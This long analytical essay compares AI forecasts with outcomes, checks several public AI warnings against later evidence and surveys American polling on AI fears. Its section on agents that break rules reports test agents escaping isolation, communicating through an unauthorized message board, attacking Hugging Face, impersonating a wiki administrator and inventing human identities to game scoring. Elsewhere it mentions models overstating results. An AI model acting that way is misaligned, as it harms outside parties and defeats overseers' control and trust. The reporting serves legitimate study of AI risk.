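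Some of the predictions about mathematics have turned out to be much too slow. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 2023 respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave a 50% chance of AI solving such a problem by about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That forecast left only a small chance of a solution by 2026. But AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the same month the survey results appeared on AI Impacts' website, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

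*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. If so, even the optimists were too cautious about mathematics. Todd had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt did predict the advance, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

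The Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% was only five of the fifteen problems, so this miss may look bigger than it was.

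No such excuse applies to FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. In July 2025 the best AI solved about 5% of Tier 4, the hardest part of the test. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The revision makes the two scores slightly less comparable, but it can't account for most of the rise. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026.

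The superforecasters seem to have learned from this. By spring 2026, their median forecast for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts, assuming it arrives this century. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts' date. Both groups thought that at the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete that reliably would take a person about three and a half hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

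A survey of 421 people's forecasts for 2025 tests more directly whether worried people exaggerate progress. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction, and half expected such AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found their median forecasts mostly good. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was too high on a test of software repairs (88% against 80.9%) and too low on one of cybersecurity (62% against 82%). They expected three leading companies to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem (2% against about 0.6%).

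### Predictions that came too soon

Experts have also been much too bold, and for much longer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same period, I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

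More recent examples come from people now famous for their warnings. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, along with Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. By September 2026 the site had settled five forecasts, and only one had come true. The site is anonymous and deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe experts in general. But people who mainly hear the loudest predictions are hearing roughly the same sample.

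Todd judges company leaders more kindly. He thinks they were a little too optimistic, and that somebody who took "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. That assessment fits Amodei's forecast about code but hardly fits Musk's. Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Its authors estimate that events moved 70% to 90% as quickly as it described.

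Surveys have erred in this direction too. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 milestones that ESPAI first asked about in 2016. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, about a contest on a public forecasting site, found that participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of publications.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would improve, while many of the worst overestimates were predictions that machines would replace a profession or match people at everything. An AI can win a mathematics medal with one ability, but to replace a radiologist it also needs reliability, legal approval and a hospital willing to change how it works. A catastrophe would also depend on much more than test scores, including what people do to prevent it, so the overestimates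 may be the more relevant precedent for judging warnings about one.

### From capable to catastrophic

The correlation between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks was close to zero, so neither skeptics nor worried experts can claim that the best forecasters tended to share their view.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people from both camps to find out why they disagreed. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy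 itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But they expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The worried group and the skeptics were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster could happen and how much warning people would get.

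In a pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, while ten superforecasters gave 8%. When told to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. But the experts gave a chance of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%, and assuming the threefold speed-up did not close that gap. The superforecasters thought physical limits and human intervention would get in the way. The exact numbers mean little with only 18 participants, but both studies found that people who agree about how AI will progress can still disagree about its consequences.

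Progress has since moved toward the faster forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish co-author, had given even odds that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. All the co-authors now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

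Faster progress should still make a forecaster somewhat more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the panel in May and June 2026 for the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median expert said 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by then. A forecaster who accepts both figures, considers only those two scenarios for simplicity, and gives the fast one a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%. If the mathematics results raised that 20% to 60%, the overall risk would be 6.8%. That is nearly double, but a catastrophe on that scale would still be unlikely.

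Time will not settle the matter either. If AI wipes out humanity, nobody will be left to check the forecasts, and survival would be only weak evidence because both groups in the tournament thought it very likely. Suppose that in 2022 you equally trusted the experts, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters, who put it at 0.38%. If humanity survives to 2100, your trust in the superforecasters should rise from 50% to just 50.7%.

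Better forecasters would have the same problem. AI systems now predict events about as well as skilled people do. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the track records of both the AI systems and the human forecasters come from questions that are answered soon after the forecasts are made.

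## Specific warnings checked against what happened

Public warnings usually lack the agreed dates and scoring rules of forecasting questions, but some are specific enough to compare with later evidence. Each of the six warnings below named an effect that outsiders could look for, and at least some of the later evidence on each comes from someone other than the company that gave the warning. The choice of examples can easily decide the result, so the six include some that skeptics like to cite, such as GPT-2 and lost office jobs, and others that worried researchers have cited since the summer of 2026, such as AI agents breaking out of tests. Six hand-picked cases still can't show how often warnings about AI come true. The verdicts apply to what the speakers said, which was often milder than the headlines.

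### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI at first published only a small version and withheld the full one because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It said it wasn't sure this was the right decision.

Critics suspected a publicity stunt. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results harder for other scientists to reproduce. OpenAI did have a reason to want attention, because it set up a for-profit arm the next month and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July.

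OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Cornell University researchers ran a survey for the company in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10. That was only slightly higher than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version, which was already public.

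No wave of machine-written propaganda followed the full release, so the warning was overstated for GPT-2. It was more accurate for GPT-2's successors. By May 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 sites publishing AI-generated news with little human oversight.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, was running Anthropic seven years later when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the company announced on April 7, 2026, that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

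Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a skeptic who quickly accused Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden" and complained that nobody outside could evaluate so powerful a model. The UK AI Security Institute did evaluate it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over its predecessors, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, pointed out that the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

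Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* gathered the public evidence in June 2026. It distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash a program or take it over. On an index built from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had judged the two models equal based on scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, or on tests so easy that both models came close to the maximum.

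The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the increase could reflect more searching rather than better searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to a complaint that he had been too alarmist in a video about the model, and put the chance that people had overstated its abilities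 at 50%.

Attacks by people using AI did rise that autumn. CyberScoop reported on November 24 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com, after fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The British agency said, however, that the attackers mostly combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, and that their methods were faster and more persistent but not new.

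The warning about exploitation came true, as did the more general warning that AI would make attacks easier. It is undecided whether Mythos was a major advance in finding flaws. The autumn's attacks don't show that Mythos in particular was too dangerous to release, because the attackers seem to have carried them out with weaker models.

### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years, AI might supply the knowledge that most people would need, and now lack, to carry out a large biological attack. The warning suits companies that don't let the public download their models, since it is an argument against allowing such downloads. But it also obliges those companies to restrict their own products.

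The best test so far is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of practical biology tasks in a laboratory. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

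With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that it was 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have helped a little or not at all, but it clearly didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Anyone judging by written tests of biological knowledge, on which AI models score very well, would have expected a much bigger effect.

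The models have improved much since then. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had reworded its higher threshold, for help with new weapons of these kinds, that summer, and that in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. These decisions are weak evidence of danger, because a cautious company may apply safeguards simply because it can't rule the danger out. Anthropic also hasn't always acted as if the danger were pressing. It introduced filters against such misuse in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in which they did not cover its contractors' conversations.

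Amodei's warning looks overstated for the models of mid-2025, the start of the period he named. Whether it is overstated for the models of late 2026 is undecided, and another trial with current models would be more useful than further argument about the old trial.

### Entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Such a warning can also sell software more directly than a warning of extinction can, because an employer who believes it may buy the product to save on salaries.

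The US unemployment rate was 4.2% when Amodei spoke and 4.4% in December 2025. At 10%, more than nine million more people would be unemployed. But job losses among the young could barely change the overall rate, since few workers are in entry-level office jobs at any one time.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for job losses from AI in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations where AI can do the most work, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to that of people the same age in occupations where it can do the least. This figure allows for changes that affected a whole firm. There was no such decline among older workers in the same occupations.

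AI may well be part of the reason, but the decline began when ChatGPT was new and could replace hardly anybody. Interest rates had just risen, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A study published that October by the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption of the labor market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. It measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing and found the pace only slightly faster than when computers and the internet spread. Both studies can be right, because young workers in a few occupations are too small a group to change the whole labor market much.

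Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030. Nothing close to it had happened by the end of 2025, and the short end of his range now looks wrong, since a 13% relative decline in the most exposed jobs is far less than the loss of half. Fortune reported in August 2026 that he had softened the prediction, but if it fails in 2030, the record should show what he said in 2025.

### AI that speeds up AI research

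In September 2026 Amodei warned that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that, unchecked, this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The claim that AI was helping to build its successors might appeal to investors. But a month earlier, Anthropic had written in its public risk report that AI sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2."

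*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Epoch AI published in October, seems to count against the warning. It tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

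METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses whether Anthropic's human researchers now improve its models faster because AI helps them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and hiring. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

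METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

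Some of the other evidence is subjective. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal emoji polls in which employees estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

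*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company may be less inconsistent than they look. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Suppose 60% of a company's usual progress comes from better methods and 40% from more computing power. If total progress doubles from 100 to 200 units a year and computing power still contributes 40, better methods must contribute 160 instead of 60, about 2.7 times as much. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, progress on methods rises only with the square root of labor, so the researchers would have to work about seven times as fast. Cotra guesses about ten times, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when people work faster. Every step in this calculation is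 uncertain, so its rough agreement with an emoji poll could be a coincidence.

Epoch AI's result is also compatible with METR's, because an assistant that sets up experiments in an hour can speed up research a great deal without having a good idea of its own. METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though employees described "signs of life".

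METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". According to Brinsa, Anthropic estimated in the private version that the speed-up was just below a factor of two but might well exceed it, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's figures.

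Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it was misleading, because someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" is unlikely to guess that the company's own figure was so close to 2. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions.

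Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify but agreed with many of its conclusions. METR's judgment is still better evidence than a company's account of itself, particularly since the result surprised people who were inclined to worry. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said it based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected, not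 on what it had observed from current models.

The warning that AI would speed up AI research was borne out, and Anthropic's August report understated the speed-up. The larger fear, that the process will feed on itself until it produces superintelligence, is still undecided, though it may not stay that way for long. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of the current trend reaches that point within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but such a shortage could still set in later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

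Outsiders may also find AI progress harder to follow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the public models' research abilities are becoming harder to measure as those abilities grow.

### Agents that break the rules

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Amodei co-wrote, warns that a system that learns to score well may do so in ways its makers never intended. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. The authors had nothing obvious to gain from this warning, and the paper got little attention outside the field.

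In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. This is close to what the 2016 paper predicted, except that the agents acted together and the victim was another company.

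Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, argues that calling agents "rogue" makes good headlines but treats software as a person and so obscures what went wrong. This is fair, because the word suggests that the agents turned against their makers, whereas METR's evidence suggests they were trying too hard to do well on a test. Moody still counts three major incidents of agents escaping containment and taking unauthorized actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and impersonated its administrator, and OpenAI apparently knew of this months before the public did. In another, agents in a test by the AI Security Institute created false human identities.

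Company insiders and outside evaluators had been studying this danger for some time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that agents used inside the companies would escape their control. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, according to The Next Web. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions.

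The 2016 warning that capable agents would break rules to get a better score came true, and people who dismissed it as science fiction should be more careful about dismissing the next one. The incidents are weaker evidence on whether an agent could resist every attempt to stop it, because people did stop these agents. They also don't show that an AI would seek power for its own purposes.

### When a warning prevents the harm

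People who gave a warning that didn't come true can reply that the warning worked. OpenAI's delay gave others time to study how to detect machine-written text. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos let companies repair flaws before criminals could find them. Sometimes the reply is correct, since a flood warning isn't false just because the town built a wall in time. But if people can give this reply for every failed warning, no warning can be shown to be wrong.

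Suppose you think a warning has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right and nobody acts, harm will follow 90% of the time. If it is wrong, the harm won't happen. When nobody acts and no harm follows, your confidence in the warning should fall from 50% to about 9%. If people instead take precautions that reduce the chance of harm from 90% to 30%, and no harm follows, your confidence should fall only to about 41%. The absence of harm is therefore weaker evidence against a warning when people have taken precautions, but it is still evidence.

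How far precautions excuse a warning that didn't come true therefore depends on how much harm they could have prevented, and the best way to find out is to look at cases without them. GPT-2 is a good comparison. OpenAI released the full model after nine months and the predicted harm still didn't occur, so the delay can't explain its absence. For Mythos, GPT-5.5 is a rougher comparison. Its hacking ability was close to that of the early version of Mythos, and Epoch AI mentions the skeptics' point that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. But by then software companies had begun to fix the flaws in their software, which would have protected them against both models.

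A trial can avoid this problem by measuring the danger before anybody is harmed, as Hong and colleagues did when they tested how much AI helped novices in a laboratory. Their two groups finished close together. If the trial used models without the filters on public chatbots, those filters can't explain the result. If the filters were on, the result applies only to the protected product, and a better trial would compare the same model with and without them.

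It would be hard to argue that Amodei's warning about jobs prevented the losses he predicted. Governments have done little since May 2025 that could have saved half of the entry-level office jobs, so if those jobs still exist in 2030, he was wrong. The warning is more likely to cause some of the losses, because employers who believe it may stop hiring graduates before AI can do their work.

If AI progress slows in 2027, Amodei could say that the companies listened to his call to slow development, and skeptics could say that explosive progress was never going to happen. Records of how much computing power the companies used and which training runs they postponed would help show who was right, but only if the companies let outsiders see them.

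## What the public fears, compared with what experts expect

Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and in all of them more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one. It is harder to tell what they fear, how strongly they fear it, and whether they are more afraid than the experts.

### The polls of 2026

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026. Looking 20 years ahead, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure.

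Several pollsters surveyed the public again in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28 by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. The poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

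Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". But 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 18, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

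Trust in the executives who warn about AI doesn't seem to explain the public's fear. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies and developers were trying to give themselves more power. So many Americans suspect the industry's motives, as the critics do, but still fear the technology.

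The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, tends to report the highest figures. Its 2026 report, *The AI Safety Majority*, is based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, conducted on June 10 and 11. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Few people are likely to object to an off switch, and respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Eighty-four percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure it is addressed. That statement makes two claims, so a voter who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to address it has no accurate answer.

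The institute published its full wording and tested several versions. A majority supported federal oversight in every version, though support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. A ban on local data centers had majority support, at 57%, when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

### Concerned, likely or important

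The share of Americans who are "concerned" about AI also depends on which answers a survey offers. Pew asks people whether they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the recent survey that Roser cites, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately in March 2026, and Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that 80% were at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. YouGov (2026) let 1,099 people choose as many words as they liked to describe their feelings, and 47% chose "concerned". A writer can therefore make Americans seem more or less worried by choosing which survey to cite.

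People can express both hope and fear in the same survey. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. More people thought it would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%).

Which generation seems more afraid also depends on the question asked. In Pew's February survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over). In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, voters aged 65 and over were by far the most likely to be more concerned than excited (73%, compared with 41% of those under 35). The samples differ, but both results could be right, since a young person may enjoy using AI and still expect to live with its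 consequences for decades.

Wording matters most when the subject is extinction. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* complained that this question is ambiguous about probability. Some people may be less worried because they allow for how unlikely extinction is, while others may be thinking mainly of how terrible it would be.

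Between May 29 and June 3, 2026, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it was likely. Only 6% of the same voters listed AI as one of their top two issues.

| What Americans were asked | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders), September 2026 | About 80% extremely or very important |
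| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat |
| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% very or somewhat |
| Is it likely that AI will make humanity extinct? | The Argument (Jain), May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Is AI one of your two top issues? | The Argument (Jain), May–June 2026 | 6% |

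One person could give nearly all of these answers without contradicting themselves. Suppose a voter puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, the median that researchers surveyed by ESPAI gave for extinction or similar disempowerment. This voter might well tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned and AP-NORC that human control was extremely important. But they would tell The Argument that extinction was not likely, and then name prices and health care as their top issues.

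The 73% is therefore not the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone, though it is easy to read it that way. In mid-September, Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, reports that about two-thirds of respondents see a moderate risk. People who see a moderate risk are not necessarily "terrified", the word used in the headline of Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

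### When the fear rose

If the famous warnings frightened the public, fear should have risen after them. Pew has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about AI. That year 37% were, according to a list of polls kept by AI Impacts. *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, from America's New Majority Project, reports that the share was 38% in December 2022 and 52% the following summer. TechSpot's *Pew survey* gives 52% again for August 2026.

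There was one large jump, in the first half of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out and ChatGPT became famous. Pew's figures can't separate the effects of these events. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is more useful because YouGov asked it both before and after the extinction statement. The figure was 46% on April 3, 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter and eight weeks before the extinction statement, and 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question on November 20. If the extinction statement frightened Americans, the effect had worn off within six months. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that only 36% of 1,110 adults surveyed in late 2024 were concerned that AI might end the human race.

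Britain may have been different. After six years of tracking, YouGov (2023) found a 10-point increase in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov linked the rise to both ChatGPT and the extinction statement, but a yearly trend can't show which mattered more.

The AI Policy Institute's own figures also show no long-run rise in concern. In the summer of 2023, the institute and YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that 62% were concerned about the growth of AI and about one in five were excited. In June 2026, the figures were 56% and 18%. In the 2023 poll, 86% also believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and 76% worried that it would threaten humanity, according to Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*. A few months later, YouGov found 43% concerned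 about the end of the human race. Questions about whether something "could" happen get a lot of agreement because almost anything could.

Public opinion of AI soured in 2026, starting well before Coxon resigned. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew worse. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had become less favorable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

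The September warnings seem to have changed general attitudes very little. Early in the year, 6 in 10 registered voters thought AI use was moving too fast, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Pew's figure was 63% in February, YouGov's was 71% in early May, and AP-NORC's was 64% in late September. Pew's figure would be 75% without the 16% who were not sure, so there is no sign of a rise. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

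Fear of catastrophe may have changed more than these general attitudes. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from September 18 to 21, suggests this. To find out, one pollster would need to have asked the same question about extinction just before September 8 and again a few weeks later.

### Liberals are more afraid than they were

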